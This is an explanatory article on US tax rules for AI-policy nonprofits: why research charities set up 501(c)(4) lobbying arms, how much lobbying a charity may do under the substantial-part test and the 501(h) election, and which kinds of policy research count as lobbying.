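# Separating Research from Lobbying in AI Governance Nonprofits

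## Why do research groups set up separate lobbying arms?

The Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI) researches AI policy and teaches American policymakers about it. Its sister organization, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lobbies for specific legislation.

American policy groups often pair a charity with a separate lobbying group, mainly because of tax law. The charity is exempt from income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code. Its donors can deduct their gifts, and in return it may do only limited lobbying. The lobbying group is a 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt "social welfare" organization that may lobby without a set limit but whose donors get no charitable deduction. A 501(c)(4) group paired with a charity in this way is called the charity's advocacy arm.

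Since 2023, several groups that work on the safety of advanced AI have paired a research charity with a separate lobbying arm. The legal reason is clear, since they want to lobby more than the law allows a charity to. They also hope people will see the charity's analysts as neutral if another organization does the lobbying, but it is much less clear that this hope is well founded.

### What policy researchers do, and who reads them

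A policy research organization, or think tank, studies public problems and what government might do about them, but it does more than write reports. In October 2026, the technology center at Brookings, a large Washington think tank, listed its new research alongside an op-ed on legal measures for AI development and a radio interview about data centers and the midterm elections. The Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI) works more closely with Congress. *Center for Responsible Innovation*, a recommendation to donors from Founders Pledge, says CRI turns policy ideas into usable proposals, holds briefings and teach-ins for policymakers, and builds coalitions.

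The most important readers are probably legislators' aides, who have to form views on many subjects quickly and worry about where their information comes from. In research summarized in Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, 94% of congressional staff named lack of time as a barrier when they used science substantively, and 76% named perceived bias in their sources. Staff therefore have reason to value short reports from think tanks that seem unbiased.

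Research can move policy without a lobbyist. The Public Affairs Council, an association for corporate and nonprofit lobbyists and communications staff, surveyed congressional staff for *Surround Sound* (2019). In the survey, 81% rated reports from prominent think tanks as influential on their member's position, compared with 75% for visits from lobbyists. Journalists can bring research to a wider audience. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) reported on the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which had launched that August. By October, when it was still only planning to lobby formally, the institute said it had met two dozen lawmakers, and Axios and Vox had picked up its research and polling.

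### What each tax status allows and costs

Neither a charity nor a 501(c)(4) group pays income tax on a surplus. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026), they differ in two significant ways: whether donors can deduct their gifts, and how much the organization may engage in politics.

The deduction is worth a good deal. For a donor who pays tax at 35% on the last dollar of income, a deductible gift of $100,000 costs roughly $65,000. The same gift to a 501(c)(4) group costs the full $100,000, because such gifts, as the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations* explains, generally do not count as charitable contributions. (The IRS, or Internal Revenue Service, is the federal tax agency.)

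In exchange for that advantage, a charity may not take part in election campaigns at all, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its activities. The IRS defines lobbying fairly narrowly, as contacting legislators or their staff to propose, support or oppose legislation, urging the public to do so, or advocating the adoption or rejection of legislation. Holding educational meetings on a policy question and pressing a federal agency to change a regulation don't count as lobbying, so a charity can do a lot of policy work without approaching the limit.

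The IRS gives a 501(c)(4) group far more freedom, letting it lobby "as its sole or primary activity" if the legislation bears on its purpose. It can also back candidates if that stays secondary to its other work. Besides the lost deduction, a group that lobbies can't receive federal grants or loans, even if it pays for the lobbying with other money. Some readers also think less of 501(c)(4) groups. Nonprofit Quarterly (2017) observed that the form had acquired "a bit of a bad name", largely because weak donor disclosure rules had made it a home for "dark money".

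### The legal reason

A single organization cannot both receive tax-deductible gifts and lobby without limit, so a group that wants to do both sets up two organizations. The Supreme Court has more or less endorsed this arrangement. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) recounts the case of Taxation With Representation, which the IRS had denied charity status because it planned to lobby substantially. The group argued that the limit on lobbying violated its freedom of speech, but in 1983 the Court held that Congress had merely declined to subsidize that speech through the tax code, not prohibited it. The justices noted that the group could lobby as a 501(c)(4) organization and set up a separate charity to receive deductible gifts for its other work.

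Alliance for Justice's legal guide *The Connection* (2018) advises a charity that needs more lobbying to either ally with existing 501(c)(4) groups or form its own. It also describes the reverse, in which a 501(c)(4) group that struggles to raise money for educational work creates a charity. Elections are another motive. Fei and Colvin (2017) note in *How to Setup and Maintain an Action Fund Affiliated with a Charity* that some charities wish they could endorse or rate candidates, which the law forbids them to do in any amount.

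A charity that chooses fixed spending limits may spend up to a fifth of a small budget on lobbying, but never more than $1 million a year. Fei and Gorovitz (2019), in *Practitioner Perspectives on Using § 501(c)(4) Organizations for Charitable Lobbying*, add that the exceptions to the definition of lobbying leave such charities free to do "large amounts of direct advocacy on legislation". They also cite a survey of more than 1,700 nonprofits, begun in 2000, in which many organizations reported doing some policy work, but infrequently and at low intensity. Fear of the rules seems to limit charities' lobbying more often than the rules themselves do. A small think tank with one part-time lobbyist may therefore have no legal need for an advocacy arm, and if it creates one anyway, it presumably has another reason.

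### The reputational reason

Fei and Gorovitz, both lawyers to nonprofits, count charities "among our most trusted institutions" and think this trust makes them persuasive to legislators. But lobbying may erode that trust. Suppose a legislative aide reads a report finding that a safety bill would cost AI developers very little. If the author's employer is campaigning for the bill, the aide has an obvious reason to doubt that the author would have published the opposite finding. If a different organization runs the campaign, the author can at least say truthfully that she isn't paid to pass bills.

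That theory is sensible, but there is less evidence than one might expect that founders act on it. The Center for Responsible Innovation's *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy* comes close to providing some when it says that the split with ARI helps each organization to "more effectively engage different audiences", but it does not mention neutrality. Fei and Colvin advise charities to take no more control over an advocacy arm than they need, and give four reasons, none of which concerns what a reader would think of the charity's research: the IRS might attribute the arm's activities to the charity, the IRS might object to an arm that exists mainly to set up a political committee, independent directors make dealings between the two organizations easier to approve, and a court might hold one organization liable for the other's debts.

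### Honest brokers and issue advocates

Readers may misjudge which analysts deserve their trust. The standard vocabulary for what analysts must do to deserve it comes from *The Honest Broker* (2007) by Roger Pielke Jr., then at the University of Colorado, Boulder. Pielke describes four roles for experts in politics. A pure scientist does research with no interest in how it is used. A science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions. An issue advocate tries to narrow the available choices, often to one. An honest broker of policy alternatives tries to clarify or add to the choices. In *SERIES*, an online introduction to the framework, Pielke compares the honest broker to the travel website Expedia, where customers can see their options without being told which to choose.

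An honest broker advising Congress on advanced AI might set out options such as binding federal standards, voluntary commitments, state regulation and no new law, with the likely consequences of each. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and other organizations instead wrote to Senate leaders to ask for government safety standards that are "mandatory, binding, and enforceable". In Pielke's terms this is issue advocacy, and the groups did it openly.

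Pielke does not object to that. The book's closing chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (Pielke, 2007), grants issue advocates "a noble role in any democracy". In a later essay, *The Most Important Questions for Scientists to Ask About Advocacy*, he dismisses the question of whether scientists should advocate as trivial, since of course they should, and asks instead why, how and with what consequences. He warns about a fifth figure, the stealth issue advocate, who argues for one outcome while posing as a pure scientist or a science arbiter. He considers this the fastest way to politicize science, and thinks it also gives honest advocates a bad name. He leveled the charge at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on climate change, for slipping assumptions into its analysis, as *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* recounts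 in Issues in Science and Technology.

The honest broker standard is hard to meet. *Devaluing Science*, in The New Atlantis, takes honest brokers to be people with no stake in the outcome, and Pielke himself finds them scarce. He doubts that one person can usually do the job, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant, so he recommends committees with good connections to policymakers. Committee members who disagree can balance one another's biases. The staff of an AI safety think tank don't provide that balance, because most of them joined out of a shared view of the problem.

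When an advocacy arm lobbies for a bill, its affiliated charity has a declared stake in that bill and can hardly act as an honest broker on it. The charity's analysts can still answer factual questions accurately. They can also argue for the bill in their own names, as think tank staff often do. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), for example, is plainly not a neutral survey of options. But analysts become stealth advocates if they select evidence to suit the arm's bill and present the result as disinterested research. Separate incorporation does nothing to prevent this and might even help to disguise it.

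A think tank can also move easily from one role to another. It acts as an honest broker when it designs a new policy, because it adds to the available choices, but it is trying to narrow those choices when it then gathers a coalition behind that policy. Founders Pledge praises CRI for doing both, and credits CRI and ARI jointly with letters urging Congress to fund AI safety work and make a federal AI safety institute permanent.

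### Lawful but distrusted, registered but trusted

Tax law limits lobbying by charities and bans them from electioneering, but it allows them to have a point of view, so a charity can follow every requirement and still look partisan. When Matsakis examined the new AI think tanks in 2023, she placed two of them in "the same broad ideological tradition" based on their funders, their founders' histories and their concerns, not their tax status. Similarly, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) puts "independent" in quotation marks because of the groups' backers.

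Measures that help the legal separation can even harm the reputational one. Fei and Colvin consider it thoroughly defensible for a charity to appoint every director of its advocacy arm. They also suggest that the charity license its name and logo to the arm, since the threat of withdrawing them keeps the arm in line. Both measures are sound ways to stop an arm from drifting away from the charity's purpose, but they also make it obvious to any observer that the two organizations are affiliated.

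Lobbying groups can also do research, and one person can do both kinds of work even when the organizations are formally separate. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is registered with the U.S. Senate under the lobbying disclosure rules, published its own blueprint for federal AI governance in August 2026. Its head of government affairs, Doug Calidas, leads its outreach to policymakers and, according to his profile at the Federation of American Scientists, has also been a research fellow at Harvard since 2022.

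Lobbyists can earn trust on factual matters. An aide who gets a false number from a lobbyist will remember it the next time that lobbyist calls, so lobbyists who expect to come back have a reason to be accurate. Legislative staff in California told Capitol Weekly that successful lobbying depends on relationships and honesty. GW Today's *Credibility on Capitol Hill* (2012) reports that researchers at George Washington University found credible information was more likely than a donation to get a congressional office's attention.

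In the Public Affairs Council's survey of 173 congressional and federal employees, 79% trusted think tanks for policy information and 61% trusted lobbyists. That gap is well outside the 7-point margin of error, so being called a lobbyist probably does reduce trust. But about 80% trusted trade associations, which exist to serve an industry and may lobby without limit, so these respondents evidently did not distrust an organization merely because it lobbied. Perhaps they valued trade associations' knowledge of their industry and allowed for their obvious interest in it. The general public is harsher on lobbyists. In a 2017 Gallup poll reported in the North State Journal's *Do lobbyists run Congress (or Raleigh)?* (2024), 58% rated lobbyists' honesty and ethics low or very low, the worst result for any profession.

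### What protection would mean

There are two ways to measure whether an advocacy arm protects a charity's analysts. The first compares the pair with a single organization that does both research and lobbying under one name. Separation helps if readers trust the charity's report more than they would trust the same report from the combined organization. The second, tougher test compares the charity with one that has no connection to lobbying. By that test, protection is complete only if the arm doesn't reduce readers' trust in the analysts at all. A pair could easily be more trusted than a combined organization but less trusted than a charity with no lobbying ties.

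A separate lobbying arm may also protect a charity's credibility better with some audiences than with others. If it worked with legislative staff, an aide whose boss opposes the arm's bill would still use the charity's figures. If it worked with federal agencies, officials would keep asking the charity's analysts for technical advice even after the arm had attacked their policies. Journalists can call the same person a researcher or an advocate, and can mention the sister organization or leave it out. Most of the public will never open the charity's report, so their opinion depends heavily on how journalists describe its source.

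Funders need a more specific assurance, that money they gave for research did not pay for lobbying. Good accounts can largely provide this, so for funders, more than for any other audience, legal separation tends to bring reputational separation with it. Legal separation has the least effect on opponents, who gain by treating the two groups as one organization however their boards and bank accounts are arranged. At most, it could make that accusation less convincing to everyone else, so that opponents have to respond to the research itself.

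## How much lobbying may a charity do?

A charity can legally lobby more than most charity leaders think. The limit depends on which of two tests applies. Under the default substantial part test, lobbying may not be a substantial part of the charity's activities, and no law or regulation gives a number for "substantial". The alternative, the 501(h) election, sets a dollar limit instead, but a charity has to opt in and few do.

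### The default test

Congress added the substantial part test to the tax code in 1934 without holding hearings. *Nonprofit Legislative Speech* (Manny, 2012) recounts that the Senate Finance Committee first approved a motion that would apparently have ended the deduction for gifts to any organization that lobbied at all. The words "substantial part" were added later, in the text that went to the floor. Senator David Reed said the target was "selfish" giving, meant to advance the donor's own interests. Congress passed the amendment even though Reed complained that it went much further than the committee had intended and called wording it an "impossible task".

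The IRS decides each case on all its facts and circumstances, including how much money the charity spends on lobbying and how much time its staff and volunteers spend on it. Court decisions have not made the line much clearer. In 1955 a federal appeals court held that lobbying was insubstantial when it took less than 5% of an organization's time and effort. In 1972 another appeals court declined to use a percentage and weighed the lobbying against the organization's objectives and circumstances. In 1974 the Court of Claims considered both the percentage and the importance of lobbying to the organization, but did not explain how it had judged importance. Manny (2012) knew of no court that had taken up the question since, and a law firm's white paper from Political Law Briefing (2026) still calls the test "vague".

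A charity can lose its tax exemption after a single year of excessive lobbying. It then owes tax on all its income, plus a tax of 5% of what it spent on lobbying that year. Managers who agreed to the spending, knowing that the charity would probably lose its exemption as a result, can owe another 5%.

When the limit on lobbying is unclear and the penalty for exceeding it is heavy, the rules mostly frighten careful charities. A House subcommittee reviewed the rules in 1987 and found, according to officials who worked on the later regulations, that they "fail to deter abusers, but do deter nonabusers". The fear is out of proportion to the risk. Researchers who study nonprofit advocacy write in The Conversation that penalties for excessive lobbying are extremely rare, though they think each case has a chilling effect on other charities.

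### The 501(h) election

In 1976, Congress gave charities an alternative set of rules. A charity can choose them by filing a one-page form at any time during the first tax year in which it wants them to apply, and the election lasts until the charity revokes it. Under these rules, the limits depend only on what the charity spends. Staff salaries and a share of overhead count, but volunteers' time does not. If an unpaid board member lobbied Congress every week, the charity would count only the expenses it paid, such as train fares.

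Churches and private foundations cannot make the election. Private foundations, which usually get their money from one donor, family or company, also face a tax on any lobbying expenditure. *Limitations on Lobbying Activities*, a guide from the law firm Venable, adds a less familiar exclusion for charities that owe their public charity status to their support of a 501(c)(4) group, a union or a trade association. A lobbying group that creates a charity to attract deductible gifts may therefore leave it subject to the default test if the charity qualifies in this way.

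The allowance is a share of the charity's exempt-purpose spending. That covers nearly everything it spends on its mission, including administration and the lobbying itself, but leaves out separate fundraising units and payments to outside fundraisers. The formula, in GovInfo's *Internal Revenue Code § 4911*, is:

- 20% of the first $500,000
- 15% of the next $500,000
- 10% of the next $500,000
- 5% of the rest, up to a total allowance of $1 million

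The charity may spend its whole allowance on direct lobbying, which is aimed at legislators and their staff, but no more than a quarter of it on grassroots lobbying, which urges the public to act on specific legislation.

A research charity that spends $5 million a year may spend up to $400,000 on lobbying, of which up to $100,000 may be grassroots. The first $1.5 million of its spending gives it an allowance of $100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 = $225,000, and 5% of the remaining $3.5 million adds $175,000.

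If the charity instead spends $500,000, all of it on direct lobbying, it exceeds its limit by $100,000 and owes a 25% tax on the excess, or $25,000. If half of the $500,000 went to grassroots lobbying, the charity would exceed its grassroots limit by $150,000. The tax applies to the larger excess, so it would owe $37,500.

| Exempt-purpose spending | Lobbying allowance | Share of spending | Grassroots limit |
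| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% | $25,000 |
| $1 million | $175,000 | 17.5% | $43,750 |
| $5 million | $400,000 | 8% | $100,000 |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% | $250,000 |
| $100 million | $1 million | 1% | $250,000 |

The formula lets small charities spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying than large ones. According to Manny, one purpose of the 1976 law was to address the concern that large charities could lobby more freely than small ones under the default test. The allowance reaches its cap when a charity spends $17 million, as the table in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* shows. Congress has not raised the cap since 1976, although prices have risen more than fivefold.

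A very large institution might therefore be able to lobby more under the vague test. If 5% of an organization's effort is insubstantial, a $100 million charity could perhaps defend spending nearly $5 million on lobbying, almost five times the cap. But it would risk its exemption by relying on a 1955 decision that another court declined to follow.

A large charity cannot multiply its allowance by splitting into several small ones. Two charities share a single limit if one can control the other's decisions on legislation, through its governing documents or seats on its board, and at least one of them has made the election. This rule applies only between charities, so an advocacy arm's spending from its own funds does not count against the charity's allowance, even if the same people sit on both boards.

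### When an electing charity loses its exemption

An electing charity that overspends in one year normally pays the tax and keeps its exemption. It loses the exemption if its lobbying spending over the current year and the previous three exceeds 150% of its combined allowance for those years. The same test applies separately to grassroots lobbying.

The $5 million charity has a four-year allowance of $1.6 million, so its ceiling is $2.4 million. It could spend $500,000 a year on direct lobbying, pay $25,000 a year in tax and stay well below that ceiling. The tax makes moderate overspending more expensive but doesn't prohibit it.

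A charity can lose its tax exemption for too much grassroots lobbying even if its total lobbying is within its overall allowance. The Treasury regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, give the example of a hypothetical charity that spends $470,000 on lobbying over four years, against an allowance of $580,000. Because $220,000 of that is grassroots lobbying, which is more than 150% of its grassroots allowance ($217,500), the charity loses its exemption the following year and has to reapply to get it back. Venable warns that a charity in this position cannot simply convert to a 501(c)(4) group.

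Some charities can lose their exemption without exceeding any dollar limit. The regulation that introduces the election, also on FindLaw, makes an exception for an "action organization". One kind of action organization campaigns for a main objective that only legislation can achieve. Manny cites a 1962 ruling in which the IRS refused charity status to an organization that mainly taught and advocated a theory of real estate taxation. A charity that existed only to win a licensing law for advanced AI would run the same risk, while one that studied the dangers of AI and sometimes backed a bill would be much safer.

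### The ban on election activity

A charity may not spend any of its lobbying allowance on elections, because the ban on taking part in campaigns is absolute. The ban dates from 1954 and is called the Johnson Amendment, after Lyndon Johnson, then a senator from Texas.

The ban was still in force in the fall of 2026, although the government no longer wanted to apply it to some speech by churches. National Religious Broadcasters, a Christian media association, had sued the IRS in 2024 with two churches and another religious group. In July 2025 the two sides proposed a settlement that would have let a church speak to its congregation about politics during a religious service. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the case on March 31, 2026. He found that two statutes, one of them a general bar on suits to block federal taxes, prevented him from approving the settlement (KPMG, 2026).

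Both sides appealed, and in September the Justice Department asked the appeals court to reverse the dismissal. *Battle over Johnson Amendment continues in court* (Brumley, 2026) reports that the court had not ruled by October 1. A reversal would not strike down the ban, because the appeal concerns only whether the judge was right to dismiss the case, according to the association's own account, *DOJ Asks Fifth Circuit to Revive NRB’s Johnson Amendment Case* (da Silva, 2026). Either way, the settlement would not help a secular think tank.

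Enforcement is weaker than the wording of the ban suggests. Hamill (2026), in *Who Has Standing to Challenge the Johnson Amendment?*, observes that the IRS is not litigating cases under it. But a research charity that endorsed candidates because of this could lose its tax exemption if later IRS leaders chose to enforce the ban.

### How much charities actually lobby

Most charities do little or no lobbying. The best recent evidence comes from *The Retreat of Influence* (Faulk, Kim and MacIndoe, 2023), which reports a 2022 survey of charities for Independent Sector, a coalition of nonprofits and funders. The researchers drew a random sample from about 290,000 active charities, balanced by size, field and state. A survey firm contacted 21,267 organizations, and 2,282 completed the questionnaire. The researchers weighted the answers to represent American charities other than hospitals and universities.

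Only 31% of charities reported any advocacy or lobbying in the previous five years. 25% said they had ever lobbied, compared with 74% in the survey from 2000 that Fei and Gorovitz cite. The response rate was low, and charities with an interest in policy were presumably more likely to respond, so 31% may be an overestimate.

The size of the decline is harder to believe. Among charities that file the standard annual tax return, the share reporting lobbying fell only from just over 4% in 2003 to 3.5% in the latest figures that Faulk and colleagues give. Tax returns and surveys measure different things, but if lobbying had fallen by two-thirds, the tax returns would probably show a larger drop.

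Ignorance of the law is probably one reason so few charities lobby. In 2022, only 32% knew that they could support or oppose federal legislation, down from 54% in 2000. But 56% of the charities that stayed out of policy said it had nothing to do with their mission. That is a fair reason for a food bank or a museum, but it hardly applies to a policy research group.

Charities that lobby tend to spend little on it. About 5,200 of the charities reporting lobbying expenses, roughly half, had made the 501(h) election. The median elector spent $10,394 a year on lobbying. The law allows that much to a charity with a budget of only about $52,000, so most electors were probably spending a small fraction of their limit.

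A small research group can therefore often lobby much more than it does without creating a second organization. With a budget of $2 million, it may spend up to $250,000 a year on lobbying, which would probably pay for a full-time lobbyist and some help. Venable advises charities to explore this option thoroughly before setting up an affiliated 501(c)(4) group.

The legal case for an advocacy arm is much stronger when a group wants to build large-scale public support for a bill. A national advertising campaign that asks voters to call their senators could easily cost millions of dollars, but even the largest electing charity may spend only $250,000 a year on grassroots lobbying before the tax applies.

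## When does policy research count as lobbying?

The spending limits apply only to work that meets the Treasury's definition of lobbying, and much of what policy analysts do falls outside it. A charity can publish a report that endorses a bill by name and send it to every member of Congress without having any lobbying to declare. But if the report's author then spends an hour helping a Senate aide improve the bill, that hour probably counts as lobbying.

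*Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines lobbying for charities that have made the 501(h) election and, with few changes, for private foundations. A message to a legislator or a legislator's staff is direct lobbying if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. A message to the public is grassroots lobbying if it does both and also encourages people to act.

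### Specific legislation and a view on it

Legislation covers the introduction, amendment, enactment, defeat or repeal of bills, resolutions and similar items by Congress, a state legislature or a local council. It also covers ballot measures, Senate votes on nominees, and treaties from the moment the president's representative begins to negotiate them. A charity that told senators what it wanted from treaty talks on AI could therefore be lobbying before the Senate had a text to vote on.

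Specific legislation includes any bill before a legislature and any specific proposal that the charity supports or opposes, even if no legislator has introduced it. In one of the regulation's examples, a newsletter praises a law passed in another state and urges readers to ask their own legislators for the same. This counts as lobbying even though no such bill exists in the readers' state. Some commenters on the draft rules wanted to keep older wording that referred to proposals about to reach a legislature. The IRS's *Grass Roots Lobbying by Public Charities and Private Foundations* (1990), which explains the final rules, rejects this idea because people fight over proposals long before anyone introduces them, and effective lobbying can stop a bill from appearing at all.

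It is less clear how detailed a proposal must be to count as specific legislation. A pamphlet asking readers to send their legislators a coupon for "a drug-free America" does not refer to specific legislation, because none of the many pending drug bills is widely known by that phrase. A pamphlet backing the "President's plan for a drug-free America" does, because people use that name for particular legislation the president has proposed. By analogy, an analyst who writes that governments should take the risks of AI seriously has clearly not proposed specific legislation, but one who proposes a federal licensing agency and specifies its powers and the models it would cover probably has.

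The Treasury also declined to define "reflects a view" and relied on examples instead, which show that a brief remark can be enough. A newsletter article reflects a view if it calls a pesticide very dangerous and adds that "fortunately" Congress will probably ban it. But a charity that gives a legislator a paper on a state's environmental problems is not lobbying if the paper takes no position on any bill or proposal.

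### The call to action

Four things count as encouraging the public to act:

- telling readers to contact a legislator, a legislator's staff or another official who helps to formulate legislation
- giving a legislator's address, phone number or similar details
- providing a petition, postcard or similar material for readers to send
- identifying legislators who will vote on the bill as opposed to the charity's view, as undecided, as the reader's own representative, or as members of the committee that will consider it

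Naming legislators in this way is an indirect call to action, and the other three are direct calls. The difference matters for the nonpartisan analysis exception, discussed below. Naming a bill's main sponsor just to identify the bill is not a call to action.

A charity that avoids all four can tell the public almost anything about a bill. *Advocacy by Section 501(c)(3) Organizations* (Roady and Eney, 2012) includes a sample newspaper advertisement in which conservation groups attack an invented wetlands bill and declare that Congress should say "NO" to it. The advertisement is generally not grassroots lobbying because it doesn't ask readers to contact anyone. But the IRS presumes that a paid mass media advertisement is grassroots lobbying if it runs within two weeks before a floor or committee vote on a highly publicized bill, takes a side on the bill's subject, and either mentions the bill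 or urges the public to contact legislators.

Some of the distinctions are very fine. An advertisement against a farm bill is grassroots lobbying if it adds that Senator Y favors the bill, but not if it says that most senators from the Farm Belt do. The government's 1986 draft of the rules drew more than 10,000 written comments. After it narrowed the definition of grassroots lobbying in 1988, it received fewer than 100. The IRS called the final definition "very lenient" and accepted that "many clear advocacy communications" would escape it.

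In ballot measure campaigns, the voters act as the legislature, so a charity that takes a side when addressing them is lobbying them directly, even without a call to action.

A charity that has not made the 501(h) election can't rely on the lenient definition either. Congress barred using the election's rules to interpret the substantial part test, and under that test a charity lobbies whenever it advocates the adoption or rejection of legislation. Roady and Eney report that lawyers generally consider the exceptions described below to cover these charities as well. Even so, an op-ed in favor of a bill might count as lobbying for a charity that has not made the election but not for one that has made it by filing a one-page form.

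### Agencies and executive rules

Executive, judicial and administrative bodies are not legislative bodies, so pressing an agency about its rules is not lobbying, however often a charity does it. In another of the regulation's examples, a state passes a law to license day care providers, and a week later an organization sends the responsible agency detailed proposed rules for carrying it out. This is not lobbying, even though the rules might matter as much to providers as the law. Asking a member of Congress to write to an agency about its proposed regulations is not direct lobbying either.

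An AI charity could use this freedom to propose safety tests to a standards agency, comment on export controls or ask the White House for an executive order. It would lose the protection if it used an agency to get at the legislature. Roady and Eney imagine environmental groups that ask the Environmental Protection Agency both to change its wetlands rules and to support their draft bill. Only the request to support the bill is lobbying. Similarly, a charity tries to influence legislation if it hands an agency a proposed budget for the agency to submit to lawmakers, unless one of the exceptions applies. (Quarterly lobbying reports use a different definition of lobbying.)

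### Nonpartisan analysis

The most valuable exception for a think tank covers nonpartisan analysis, study or research, which the regulation describes as "an independent and objective exposition of a particular subject matter". The author may advocate a position, but unsupported opinion does not qualify. The work must contain a "sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for readers to form their own opinion.

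In one of the examples, an organization examines the advantages, disadvantages and costs of using pesticides, controlling them and developing alternatives. Its report concludes that the harms outweigh the benefits and that legislators should act promptly. The report qualifies because it also gives readers the case against that conclusion. In another example, an organization hires a consultant to write a fact sheet that calls for curtailing pesticide use and discusses the merits of several pending bills. The fact sheet does not qualify because the consultant cites the experiments that support its conclusion and omits those that don't.

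A report on licensing frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, would likewise need to cover the likely cost to small developers, any evidence that licensing would entrench the largest companies, and alternatives such as audits or liability for harm. The report can then recommend licensing and endorse a bill that would create it. The regulation sets no minimum length for the discussion of opposing arguments.

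This tolerance for conclusions comes from the older question of what makes a charity educational. *Education, Propaganda, and the Methodology Test*, an IRS training text by Thomas and Fontenrose, traces it to 1919, when a Treasury regulation denied educational status to associations formed to spread "controversial or partisan propaganda". The courts applied that idea inconsistently. In 1930 Judge Learned Hand called propaganda "a polemical word used to decry the publicity of the other side". By 1959 the Treasury had settled on judging an organization's methods instead of its aims, and it adopted the "full and fair" wording that the lobbying rules later borrowed.

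In 1980 a federal appeals court held that this "full and fair" test was unconstitutionally vague, partly because it thought trying to separate fact from unsupported opinion was futile. *Big Mama Rag*, a feminist newspaper whose editors refused to print anything they thought would damage the women's movement, had challenged the IRS's refusal to treat its publisher as a charity. The IRS then proposed more specific warning signs, including distorted facts, heavy use of inflammatory language, and conclusions based more on strong emotion than on objective evaluation. In 1983 the same court said that these made the test less vague, but did not decide whether they made it constitutional. The Treasury still used the phrase again in its 1990 lobbying rules. The uncertainty is mostly a problem for polemical writers, and much less of one for an analyst who cites the best opposing evidence and explains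 why it doesn't change the conclusion.

The charity must also make the work available to the public or to government bodies, and may not direct it only to people interested in one side. Alliance for Justice's *The Nonpartisan Analysis, Study, or Research Exception to IRS Lobbying Rules* gives the example of a charity that mails a report to every member of a legislature, which is broad enough. Mailing the report only to one party's members would not meet the requirement. Timing must be balanced too, so a charity that broadcast a program supporting a pesticide bill on Thursday evening and one opposing it at seven on Sunday morning would not qualify.

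A direct call to action disqualifies a study from the exception, however balanced the study is, but an indirect call does not. For example, a full and fair study can endorse a Senate bill and name the undecided senators on the committee, but it becomes grassroots lobbying if it tells readers to write to those senators. Several commenters asked the IRS to overlook a direct call that was incidental to an otherwise nonpartisan document, but the IRS refused.

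### Technical advice, broad problems and self-defense

A charity may also give technical advice to a legislative body or one of its committees without lobbying, if the body or committee asks for it in writing. A request from one member isn't enough, and the answer has to be available to every member. The advice needn't be balanced, and it may include opinions that the body or committee requested or that relate directly to its question.

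Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), whose rules on technical advice also govern electing charities, whether a report qualifies for the technical advice exception depends heavily on who asked for it and how. For example, an organization might send a senator a report opposing a Supreme Court nominee. The report does not qualify if the senator's staff asked for it by telephone, or even if the senator asked for it in a signed letter. It does qualify if the committee considering the nomination asked in writing for an evaluation of the nominee's legal writings and a recommendation. A charity can often get the right letter by asking for it, since Roady and Eney describe congressional staff as familiar with the exception and generally quite willing to cooperate.

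Analysts can discuss broad social and economic problems with legislators without it counting as lobbying, even when bills on the same subject are pending, if they don't address the merits of a specific proposal or directly encourage anyone to act on legislation. A briefing for Senate aides on how AI might help people build biological weapons could fall under this exception, as long as the speaker didn't recommend a particular bill. Unlike the exception for nonpartisan analysis, this one doesn't let an author judge a bill, but it also doesn't require a full and fair account of the facts.

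Finally, under the self-defense exception, a charity can lobby legislators without limit on measures that might affect its existence, its powers and duties, its tax exemption or the deductibility of gifts to it. The exception never covers appeals to the public. An AI charity could use it to lobby against a bill to end the charitable deduction, but not to seek public money for its own programs, because that would affect only the scope of its work. Alliance for Justice's *The Self-Defense Exception to Lobbying* (2026) warns that the IRS interprets the exception narrowly and has issued no precedential guidance on whether it covers charities that have not made the 501(h) election, though two internal IRS memoranda suggest that it does.

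### When an advocacy arm uses the charity's report

The subsequent-use rule is meant to stop a charity from evading the limit on grassroots lobbying by publishing a report, counting the cost as research, and then mailing out the same report with a note asking people to call their senators. The rule covers material that takes a view on specific legislation but did not originally contain a direct call to action. If someone later adds such a call, the cost of preparing the report can count as grassroots lobbying spending.

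When a charity distributes a report with a call to action, the report itself counts as lobbying only if the charity prepared it primarily for that use. The charity is safe if it also gives the report a substantial distribution without the call, beforehand or at the same time. For a nonpartisan study, "substantial" depends on the circumstances, including how the charity and similar organizations usually distribute such work. For one-sided material, the nonlobbying distribution must be at least as extensive as the lobbying one.

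The Alliance for Justice fact sheet applies the stricter standard to nonpartisan studies too, which is more cautious than the regulation requires. In the regulation's own example, an organization spends $5,000 on a balanced report. It first sends the report to universities and newspapers and advertises it in its newsletter, then mails it to 10,000 people with a letter asking them to contact their legislators. Only the costs of the letter, and of copying and mailing the report with it, count as lobbying. The research costs don't, even though the organization produced the report primarily for use in a lobbying campaign.

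The rule is also limited to costs that the charity paid less than six months before the report was first used with a direct call to action.

An advocacy arm's use of the report can count against the charity. If the charity has not made a substantial distribution of the report, the IRS weighs all the circumstances to determine the charity's purpose. One particularly relevant factor is whether the charity itself, a related organization or an unrelated one used the report to lobby. When the user is unrelated, the IRS needs clear and convincing evidence of a lobbying purpose, including evidence that the two organizations cooperated or colluded. This requirement does not apply when the user is related, and an arm that shared the charity's name and directors would be hard to treat as unrelated.

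Suppose a charity pays $30,000 toward a report in January and $20,000 in May, and shows the finished report to almost nobody. On September 1, its advocacy arm emails the report to the public and asks people to call their senators. The six-month cutoff is March 1, so at most the $20,000 paid in May counts as grassroots lobbying. If the charity spends $500,000 a year, $20,000 would be four-fifths of its annual grassroots limit. The charity could have avoided the problem by publishing the report widely first.

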